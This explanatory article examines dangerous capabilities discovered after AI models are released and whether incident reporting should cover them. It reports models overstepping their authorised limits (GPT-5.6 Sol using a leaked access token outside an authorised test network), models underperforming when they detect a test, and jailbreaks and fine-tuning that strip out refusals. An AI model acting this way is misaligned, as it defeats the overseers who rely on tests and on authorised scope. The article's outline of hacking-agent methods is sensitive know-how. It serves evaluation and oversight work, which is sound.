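# Dangerous capabilities discovered after an AI model's public release, and whether they should be reported as incidents

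## What developers report before release, and what an incident report is for

AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, and they now commonly publish the results. After release, other people use the model, build software around it, and sometimes attack it. Occasionally one of them makes a capability discovery, meaning they show that the model can do something dangerous that the developer had not reported. Governments and companies already run schemes for reporting AI incidents, which are roughly events in which an AI system has done harm. It is unsettled whether those schemes should also cover capability discoveries that have so far hurt nobody.

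Suppose a model is on sale, and its published tests rate it as weak at breaking into computer networks. Six weeks later, a security researcher connects it to better tools, and it breaks into one test network after another. The model has not changed, and nobody has committed a crime. Does the researcher have to tell the developer? Does the developer have to tell a regulator, or its other customers? Something similar happened in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 with a modest rating for hacking, and eight days later *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that the model broke into nearly twice as many targets as the models XBOW's software had used before.

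Most of the rules that might apply concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, answering questions about virology and operating a computer, whereas older AI systems each did one. Laws usually define frontier models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make the model, because "near the highest" is too imprecise. The models' generality also makes them hard to test. People use them for so many purposes that no set of tests can anticipate every way they might fail, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out in its review of the evidence, which more than 100 experts helped to write.

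### How developers test for dangerous abilities

Developers usually report their tests and the results in a system card, a document published with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a typical example. Its sections on dangerous capabilities cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and the model's ability to do AI research by itself.

OpenAI tested GPT-5's hacking ability in two ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a program or website. OpenAI collected more than a hundred of these, from high-school to professional level, gave the model a Linux computer with common attack tools installed, and measured how often it succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. A cyber range, which is closer to a real attack, is a simulated network where the model must work out a plan, get in, and chain several exploits together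 to reach a goal. OpenAI ran each of its five ranges thirty times. The main GPT-5 reasoning model solved none of them without hints. A smaller version of GPT-5 solved one of the easier ones twice. OpenAI thought the likely reason was that the larger model tended to make shorter attempts.

Developers have to test biological capabilities more indirectly, because it would be irresponsible to ask a model for a pathogen and then check whether it works. OpenAI assumes that beginners struggle most with laboratory skill, especially knowing what to do when an experiment fails. Its testers therefore put a mistake into a laboratory procedure, describe the failed result and ask the model what went wrong. Scientists with doctorates answer the same questions, and their scores set the bar. The results can conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 48% on a set of unpublished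 procedures, where a strong expert scores about 36%, but 41% on a published set, where the bar is 54%. A more direct but much more laborious method is to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at the harmful task with the model than with the other tools available.

Tests of autonomy measure how long and complicated a job the model can finish alone. METR, a research nonprofit, spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 and estimated its "time horizon" at about two and a quarter hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The uncertainty range was 65 minutes to four and a half hours. METR judged it unlikely that the model could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control. Those judgments relied on assurances from OpenAI. According to the card, one was that there were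 no known elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve the model's performance.

These scores mean little without a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models by December 2025, and nine of those policies contained such thresholds. OpenAI's policy has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards are in place. At Critical, safeguards must apply even during development. GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety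 overview* (2026), it can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

A late discovery can matter so much because safeguards depend on capability thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution and applied the safeguards for that level. It rated the model below High in hacking, so its policy did not require the High-level safeguards there. If a test wrongly places a model below a threshold, the company sells it without safeguards that its own policy would have required.

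### Why a test score depends on the tester

A test can underestimate a model's capabilities because a model does not display everything it can do on request. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. Testers can word the task better, give the model more computation, or fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. They can also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or helper agents. Each of these methods can raise the score, but testers can't try everything. OpenAI cautioned in both system cards that its results were a lower bound, and that more prompting, more fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal greater capabilities.

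*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how much more models can do with far larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers also let the models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room, and submit repeated answers. They kept the setup simple on purpose, to establish a minimum for what simple methods can bring out. On 71 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, all ten models examined were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens, so the study did not find the limit of their hacking ability.

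How much extra computation helps depends on the task. On a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On a set of medical conversations, an even larger increase added almost nothing. Hacking seems to be among the tasks that benefit most. On two simulated networks, AISI measured gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get them. In another set of hacking tasks, AISI found that the model solved about 8% only with the larger budgets, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that it couldn't do them.

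Refusals can also lower scores, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests and a declined exam question is marked wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a multiple-choice test of hands-on biological knowledge, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The expert bar was 80%, so whether the model cleared it depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI used the higher figure. Models have also become better at telling a test from ordinary use, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested. Bengio and colleagues count this among the reasons that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

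Scores can also be too high. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI suspected that the model was partly recalling old flaws from its training data. But capability discoveries come from scores that are too low, and only seven of the twelve company policies that METR reviewed included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

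### Capability, safeguard failure, misbehaviour and misuse

People often confuse four kinds of bad news about a released model. These need different remedies, and only one is a capability discovery.

A capability is something a model can do, even if nobody can get the released version to do it. To test GPT-5's biological capabilities, OpenAI prepared a "helpful-only" variant that was trained not to refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave this variant a DNA fragment design task, and it scored 0.975 out of 1. The ordinary version refused every prompt in the same series. A customer who had used only the ordinary version would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 could not do the task.

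A safeguard is a measure, such as trained refusals or a filter, that stops a model from using a capability it has. Safeguards can fail without any change in the model's capabilities. Researchers have bypassed some models' refusals by rewording a harmful request in the past tense, an example that Bengio and colleagues cite. This kind of workaround is called a jailbreak, and it need not reveal a new capability. If the developer has already measured what the model can do with its refusals off, the developer learns about a weakness in the safeguard but nothing new about the model's capabilities.

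Misbehaviour is a model's own tendency to do things that nobody asked for or permitted. AISI once authorised a group of AI agents to attack only a simulated network. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions outside that limit, one of them using a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view. AISI had not specified how the agents could use the open internet, and it says this may have contributed.

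In a case of misuse, a person uses the model to do harm. AI companies' security teams have reported that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools to help with cyberattacks. Such an attack may not need a hidden capability or a broken safeguard, because much of a hacker's work looks like ordinary programming.

A developer can patch a broken filter, train a misbehaving model further or confine it more tightly, and close a criminal customer's account. After a capability discovery, there may be nothing to patch and nobody to ban, but the estimate of what the model can do has changed, and perhaps also the protections that the developer's own policy requires. In practice, these four kinds of event overlap. Someone who gets past a model's refusals and receives better help than the system card would lead one to expect has found both a safeguard failure and a capability. Distinguishing them is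 still useful because the duty to tell somebody is least obvious for the capability, where no rule has been broken and nothing has malfunctioned.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Safety engineers in other industries have long distinguished three stages on the way to harm: hazards, near misses and incidents. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as the sale of a model that can break into hospital networks. If an intruder uses that model to get into a hospital's systems, but a technician happens to notice and disconnects the systems before anything stops working, that is a near miss, because a serious incident could have happened and did not. If the systems go down and the hospital has to turn patients away, it is an incident. Laws and international bodies draw these lines differently, and where they draw them matters a good deal. Even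 Bengio and colleagues describe incident reporting in two ways. In one place they describe it as recording cases where AI has caused harm, while their glossary includes failures and misuse that were only potentially harmful. A researcher's laboratory demonstration of a dangerous capability fits neither description well.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case that illustrates who receives such reports. A company raises the number of requests that customers can send to its model each hour. Users find that agents built on the model, which used to stall after a few minutes, now work, and a small industry grows up around them. Later, journalists discover that someone has been using such agents to destabilise the government of a small country. The company's security team sees the story, restores the old limit for most users and tells its customers.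 It also informs the relevant government agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and other developers through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

In that story, the first reports come from journalists. Users had discovered the capability earlier, when they noticed that their agents had become usable, but nobody reported it officially. A report at that point would have reached the company while the limit on requests was still easy to restore.

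The first purpose of an incident report is to let somebody respond. O'Brien and colleagues list what a developer can do once it knows about a problem: block particular users, slow the model down, switch off a feature, forbid certain uses, or in the extreme case withdraw the model. Reports also let people learn from others' mistakes as well as their own. Developers know things about their models that regulators and researchers do not, and Bengio and colleagues name the lack of incident reporting as one reason it is hard to tell how well current safety practices reduce risk. When a capability is discovered after release, a report would show which tests underestimated the capability and what outsiders did that the testers had not.

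Reports also warn others. Many businesses run their products on the same few models, so one researcher's finding may concern thousands of companies. It may also concern rival developers, if their models respond to the same methods. Warnings matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot restrict access to such a model or withdraw it, which is why O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework. An early warning may be the only useful thing a report can still provide to people whose networks the model can break into.

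## How a released model comes to do more than its tests showed

Outsiders get more out of a released model by building better software around it, paying for more computation, fine-tuning it, or asking it for something the developer never tried.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques such as connecting a model to a web browser, showing it a few solved examples, or generating a hundred answers and submitting the best one. Because results on different benchmarks are hard to compare, the paper converts each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of five means that a model without the technique would need five times as much training compute to reach the same score. Most of the techniques reviewed had gains above five, and some had gains above 20. With one scaffold, GPT-3.5 outscored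 an ordinarily prompted GPT-4 on a programming test, although GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much compute to train.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warned that a technique often helps with only one kind of task, whereas more training helps with nearly everything. But even if the figures are inexact, far more people can extend a model than can train one, because the fine-tuning that some techniques require typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They suggested that developers might keep a "safety buffer" by adding protections at a capability level somewhat below the one they consider dangerous.

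By 2024, the testing organisation Apollo Research had named the problem the "evals gap". METR had also found that the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on some tasks, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

### Better scaffolds and more computation

A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold runs any command in that text, adds the result to what the model reads next, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The scaffold's developer must decide, among other things, which tools the model gets, what happens after an error, and which parts of a long run to keep when it no longer fits into the amount of text the model can read at once. A bad choice on any of these can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

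In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured how much the choice of scaffold changes a model's score, with hypotheses registered in advance. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a simple loop, a version with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles, and one that writes a complete plan before it starts. On the harder questions, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by about 6.

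The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had a somewhat different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect the problem to go away as models improve. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder questions the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from a change of scaffold.

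Computation has an even larger effect on some tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's hacking ability by how long a person would need for the tasks it completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model broke into it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

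AISI used the 2.5-million-token budget for its regular measurements. It explains that without this cap, recent models succeed so often on its narrower hacking tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon.

Studies disagree somewhat about how long agents keep improving as they use more tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though the gains eventually diminished. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports a plateau across ten models. The second study left out methods that compress a model's earlier work, and AISI's agents relied on such a method to keep going, which may explain part of the difference.

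The gain that tests miss also depends on how small their token budget was. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. But developers already test on those tasks with large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues found that exceeding the usual budgets added only 1.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.3 on another.

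Extra computation seems to help most where an agent can check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on very hard exam questions. This added about 9 points without feedback and about 25 when the models were told whether each answer was right. Someone attacking a computer gets that kind of feedback automatically, because they can see whether an exploit worked.

Budget and time limit how thoroughly developers can test a model before release. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, an average run at 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. That is cheap for a person with one target in mind, but a developer has to run many tasks, several times each, and usually wants results before a launch date. A more basic obstacle is that the best scaffold may not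 exist yet at release. XBOW's result with GPT-5 depended on software that XBOW had built for its own business.

Any customer can buy more computation. A private scaffold benefits only its owner, but once somebody publishes it, every customer can use it. The developer can still restrict use if the model runs on the developer's servers.

Some laboratory gains don't carry over to a real attack. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching a private copy of a program for flaws may be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably can't.

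### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself and can remove its refusals, improve its skill in a particular field, or both. Developers of open-weight models had often reported only how reliably the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they therefore acted as an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

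The released version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it declined to answer. Experts score about 20%, and the fine-tuned version beat them. It improved partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it was better at biology. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The model failed mostly because of ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early, and practice on hacking problems did not fix them. None of the versions got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

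On average, the fine-tuned model performed below o3, an older OpenAI model that had not reached the company's High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after the fine-tuning. It also says that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it, which is why OpenAI ran the exercise.

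This test was unusually thorough, but it could still have missed something. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training dataset was fairly small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffolds were basic. A group with better data might get further. Most outsiders have fewer resources than OpenAI, but they can take as long as they like and build on what others have published.

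*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates further training, such as fine-tuning, that makes a model more likely to produce something it could already produce from training that extends the range of what it can produce. This distinction matters for deciding whether the developer's test was wrong. If a short round of training brings out an ability the model already had, the test missed it, but if somebody uses a large collection of expert data to teach the model a new skill, the original score may have been correct. In practice it can be hard to tell which has happened, and if the training costs little, the distinction makes little difference to the people at risk.

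The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and withdraw it. Anyone with the skill and hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model and post the result online for people who couldn't have done the fine-tuning themselves. Wallace and colleagues mention several open models that already had "uncensored" versions in circulation.

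### Users who try something new

Sometimes a user asks for something unusual and the model does it, without anyone building or training anything. This happened with historical ciphers in autumn 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, gave the model an encrypted letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The letter, two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, had sat unread in an online archive. According to Tyson (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, Church supplied a single image and a single prompt. Six hours later the model had deciphered the text, which described the positions of French and allied troops. Church had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking, The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports. After going over the solution for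 a few evenings, Church asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it.

Other people were doing much the same thing. In September, the blog post *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) described a solution to a cipher from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers. Another user asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could break any of the unsolved Enigma messages on a website about wartime cryptography. According to an account quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026), the model chose the message that looked most promising, guessed that it contained a repeated place name, wrote its own software to simulate the Enigma machine and search for the key, and found it. On 20 September, somebody broke another of the site's messages with Claude Opus 5, made by the rival company Anthropic. By mid-October,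 Tomokiyo said, AI had cracked most of the ciphers on the list of 50, all within about a month.

The old codebreaking methods work on many such ciphers, but they are slow, and historians have more important things to do. Church thought that AI mostly added "persistence", and these results don't show that the models discovered a new kind of codebreaking. Some of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list remain unsolved because there is less related material to help the models. The surprise was mostly that an amateur could now get, within a day and with little effort, solutions that only a few dedicated hobbyists would have worked on before.

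A developer could easily miss this. Tests normally need questions with known answers, and nobody had the answers to these. OpenAI has used cryptography puzzles in its hacking tests, but those come from competitions. A tester would think of trying a Napoleonic letter only if they knew such letters existed and cared about what they said. No developer can employ an enthusiast for every subject, but a popular model attracts enthusiasts for many subjects within days of its release.

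The wording of a request can also change how well a model performs the same task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that encouraging a model to reason "step by step" improved results on many benchmarks by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would, and it cost nothing to set up. Such techniques spread fastest because they fit in a message, and everyone with access to the model can use them as soon as they hear about them.

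### Does the ability belong to the model or to the system around it?

When an outsider gets a surprising result with a new scaffold, the cause may be the scaffold or the model. A simple way to find out is to run what could be called a swap test, which tries the same scaffold with a different model and then the same model with a different scaffold.

In an invented example, a company sells model B, the successor to its model A. According to the system card, B solved 15 out of 100 hacking tasks in a plain scaffold, while A had solved 10. A security firm then builds a new scaffold, in which B solves 55 of the same tasks. The firm also runs A in the new scaffold, and A solves 20.

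| Tasks solved out of 100 | Plain scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (older) | 10 | 20 |
| Model B (newer) | 15 | 55 |

In the plain scaffold, model B solves 5 more tasks than model A. Switching to the new scaffold lets A solve 10 more. If these gains added up, B would solve 25 tasks in the new scaffold. It solves 55, so the other 30 come from the combination. B can evidently use something in the new scaffold that A can't, and this didn't show up in B's system card because the company had tested B only in the plain scaffold.

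If A had instead solved 50 tasks in the new scaffold, the finding would be mainly about the scaffold. Customers of the older model could already have had nearly the same ability, and developers of similar models should probably try the scaffold on theirs. If the firm had got 55 from B in the company's own plain scaffold, the new scaffold would not explain the higher score. Something else, perhaps the token budget, must have held the original score down.

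*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical agents, uses a more formal version of this idea. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the scaffold, an interaction between the two, and random variation between runs. In the invented case, the overall average is 25. Model B averages 35, or 10 above that, and the new scaffold averages 37.5, or 12.5 above it. Model B scores 55 with the new scaffold, which leaves 7.5 for the interaction (55 − 25 − 10 − 12.5). This 7.5 is the earlier 30 tasks divided among the four cells of the table. Squaring the effects and adding them over all four cells gives 400 for the model, 625 for the scaffold and 225 for the interaction, so the scaffold and the interaction together account for 68% of the variation.

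Real experiments have produced similar patterns. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models of similar ability in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. Each model came first in one scaffold. The exact rankings don't mean much, because some leads were as small as half a point and each combination was run only twice, but the larger effect of the scaffold is harder to dismiss.

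But Zhang and colleagues had deliberately chosen models that were close together. When the gap is bigger, the choice of model matters a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects figures in which replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the score on a programming benchmark from 49.0% to 73.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also varied with the scaffold, from 33.6% to 53.6%. For newer Claude models the range was much narrower, from 73.2% to 77.6%. That narrower range is hard to reconcile with Starace's finding that the strongest Anthropic model gained the most, so it seems too early to say whether scaffolds are becoming less important.

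Swapping one model for another can also show that an ability is older than it looks. When Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and devices, the model found serious security flaws that nobody had known about. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that the previous model, GPT-5.5, had also found the most severe ones.

Swap tests need to be repeated because an agent's performance varies between runs. In a small experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by the equivalent of four tasks out of 15. Random variation was equivalent to about two tasks, so a single comparison could easily mislead. One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but not how reliably it does it or whether the scaffold was responsible.

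Zhang and colleagues argue that a comparison between models has to isolate the model's contribution, even though they accept that people always use a model with some software around it. The same reasoning answers the objection that it is artificial to separate the model from its scaffold when a capability is discovered. The distinction doesn't matter to a hospital whose network is under attack, but somebody has to make it to decide which system card is now wrong, which other models might have the same ability, and whether restricting one model would help.

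Evaluators will not always be able to separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain from long runs came from each. But it found that newer models made better use of the extra budget than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the models contributed a good part of the gain.

### When the developer makes the change

Developers also update their models after release, raise usage limits and add tools such as a browser or memory. These changes may well make a model more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that incremental updates could bring new risks if developers released them without the checks the original model went through.

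A planned change differs from a capability discovery because the developer knows about it beforehand. The developer chooses the release date, has both versions, and can rerun the old tests before any customer gets the new one. If the results are worrying, it can delay the release. When a capability is discovered after release, customers already have access to it, and the developer may be among the last to know. A rule can therefore require testing before a planned change, but can only require a response to a discovery.

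A planned change to a model can also lead to a capability discovery. Suppose a company adds a browser to its model, tests the combination and finds nothing alarming. A month later, a user shows that the browser makes the model far better at planning an attack. The company planned the change, but the finding is still a capability discovery because the company's tests missed it.

Developers can update a model without announcing it, which also makes it harder for outsiders to tell why a score changed. If a score goes up between March and June, the cause may be a change to the model behind the same product name rather than the researcher's new scaffold. Some developers offer dated versions that stay the same, but not for every model. Starace could not fix the exact version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and listed this as a risk for anyone who tries to repeat the experiment.

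## Hacking abilities that outsiders found in released models

Hacking is probably the easiest dangerous ability for outsiders to test, because they don't need a laboratory and can attack a private copy of real software without hurting anybody. In several such tests since 2024, outsiders have found abilities that the developer had not reported, although their results are often hard to compare with the developer's own.

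### GPT-4 agents in 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the document that accompanied the model in March 2023, reported that the model offered hackers little help. GPT-4 could draft phishing emails and explain some software flaws, but it was no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws and worse at finding new ones. Outside security experts hired by OpenAI to test the model found that it was poor at building exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw.

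Eleven months later, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, gave GPT-4 a web browser, a command line and six public documents about web security. They built 15 test websites, each with a different kind of flaw, and told the agent to hack each one without telling it what the flaw was. The agent had five attempts per site, each limited to ten minutes. It succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15 sites (73%), while GPT-3.5 succeeded on one and eight open models on none. Building the agent took as few as 85 lines of code. Without the documents and detailed instructions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 13%.

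Fang and colleagues also tried the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and neglected. The agent found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information.

Chris Rohlf, a security specialist who used to test web applications for a living, criticized the study in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). He pointed out that existing tools had automated the same kinds of attack for years. Fang and colleagues had not run those tools on their test sites, so their study couldn't show that GPT-4 gave an attacker any advantage. Rohlf also thought that finding one flaw in 50 neglected websites was a poor result. Fang and colleagues had withheld their instructions and the details of the test sites for safety reasons. This seemed unnecessary to Rohlf for such well-known attacks, and it meant that nobody else could judge how hard the sites were to hack.

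A second study two months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), tested an agent on 15 known flaws in real open-source software. A "one-day" flaw is already public, but some users have not yet patched it. When the agent received the official description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 in at least one of five attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. This time the researchers did try two standard security scanners, and neither exploited any of the flaws. But the researchers couldn't run the scanners on several of the flaws, because the scanners don't handle flaws of that kind.

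The agent could also search the web, so it may have looked up published exploits. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found them for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long, with links in the US government's vulnerability database. GPT-4 failed to exploit one flaw when Rohlf gave it only the official description, because the description lacked a detail that the published exploits included. This was an informal check on a single flaw, but it is consistent with what happened when Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions. The agent then correctly identified the flaw in five cases but could exploit it in only one.

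An agent that finds a published exploit and applies it without help is useful to an attacker, and OpenAI's 2023 document did not indicate that GPT-4 could do this. But the studies are weak evidence that GPT-4 could devise its own exploits. They also used a later version of the model than OpenAI's experts had tested, since the second study gives GPT-4's knowledge cutoff as November 2023, eight months after the original release. The agents also ran on developer tools that OpenAI had recently launched. OpenAI's changes may therefore account for some of the difference between the document and the studies.

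Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about both studies before publishing them. OpenAI asked them not to release the instructions used in the second study, and the researchers agreed to share those only on request. At the time of the first study, OpenAI's service did nothing to block the agent's attacks.

In 2024, the agents struggled most with flaws that nobody had described to them. Schneier's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* quotes the abstract of a follow-up study, in which single agents still did badly on such flaws but teams of agents could exploit some. Models have also become much better at writing exploits. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits by itself from 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. Rohlf's criticism was reasonable for GPT-4, but it doesn't apply to current models.

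### o3 and a flaw in the Linux kernel

OpenAI released its o3 model in mid-April 2025 and rated its hacking ability below High. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 59% of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges when given twelve attempts at each. The model could not get through either of two simulated networks unless the testers gave it part of the solution.

About five weeks later, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) described a discovery made almost by accident in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. Heelan had been checking ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and had found a flaw by hand. To test whether o3 could find the same flaw, Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of relevant code and ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in eight runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in three out of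 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, again 100 times. It found the known flaw only once, but its other reports included a real flaw that Heelan had not known about, which the Linux developers have since fixed. From reading that report, Heelan also realised that the repair proposed for the first flaw was inadequate.

Heelan gave o3 no scaffold or tools, but did supply some expertise by choosing which code to include, specifying what type of flaw to look for, and briefly explaining how ksmbd works. Somebody also had to pick the real flaw out of the results, and Heelan estimated about 50 false reports for every true one. A reader objected that the new flaw closely resembled the one Heelan was using as a test, and that Heelan, rather than o3, had discovered it while going through the model's mistakes. Heelan replied that it doesn't matter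 if 99% of the reports are nonsense, provided you have a way to check them.

This seems right for an expert, who can check the reports, but a beginner would have had 50 plausible false alarms and no good way to rule them out. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much o3 could help a skilled researcher than of what it could do alone. The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 suggests that part of the ability was already available from another company, although Heelan reported that comparison only for the known flaw.

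Heelan's result doesn't contradict the scores in OpenAI's system card, because those tests didn't measure the same ability. OpenAI had tested o3 on puzzles and purpose-built networks, neither of which required the model to find an unknown flaw in widely used software. OpenAI's own hacking tests for GPT-5 that August had the same gap, since they again used capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks.

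### XBOW's result with GPT-5

XBOW sells automated penetration testing, which means attacking customers' systems with their permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. It therefore had a commercial reason to announce that its software brought out abilities OpenAI had missed. It was also unusually well placed to find them, because it regularly runs the same software with different companies' models.

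OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, reports that the main reasoning model did about as well as o3 on capture-the-flag challenges. The smaller version had improved on the simulated networks, but OpenAI concluded that none of the GPT-5 models reached its High level for hacking. The card also reports tests by Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular, on 36 challenges of its own. GPT-5 did better than o3 on these and solved several that o3 could not. It solved 17 of the 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Because it failed all the hard ones, Pattern Labs concluded that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

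XBOW announced its result on 15 August. Its software runs agents that each specialise in a different class of flaw. A coordinator selects what to pursue and records what the agents find. The agents use security tools that XBOW designed for language models, because models have trouble using tools made for people. Before XBOW reports an exploit, a separate program checks that it works.

XBOW's agent had got its best results from a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. When de Moor and Ziegler replaced the mixture with GPT-5, the agent's success rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%.

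XBOW then tried GPT-5 on live websites. The week before, at the Black Hat security conference, XBOW had demonstrated its agent on real targets from HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite researchers to look for flaws. When it repeated the run with GPT-5, the agent hacked nearly twice as many targets in the same time. De Moor and Ziegler noted that the run was very short compared with a full penetration test.

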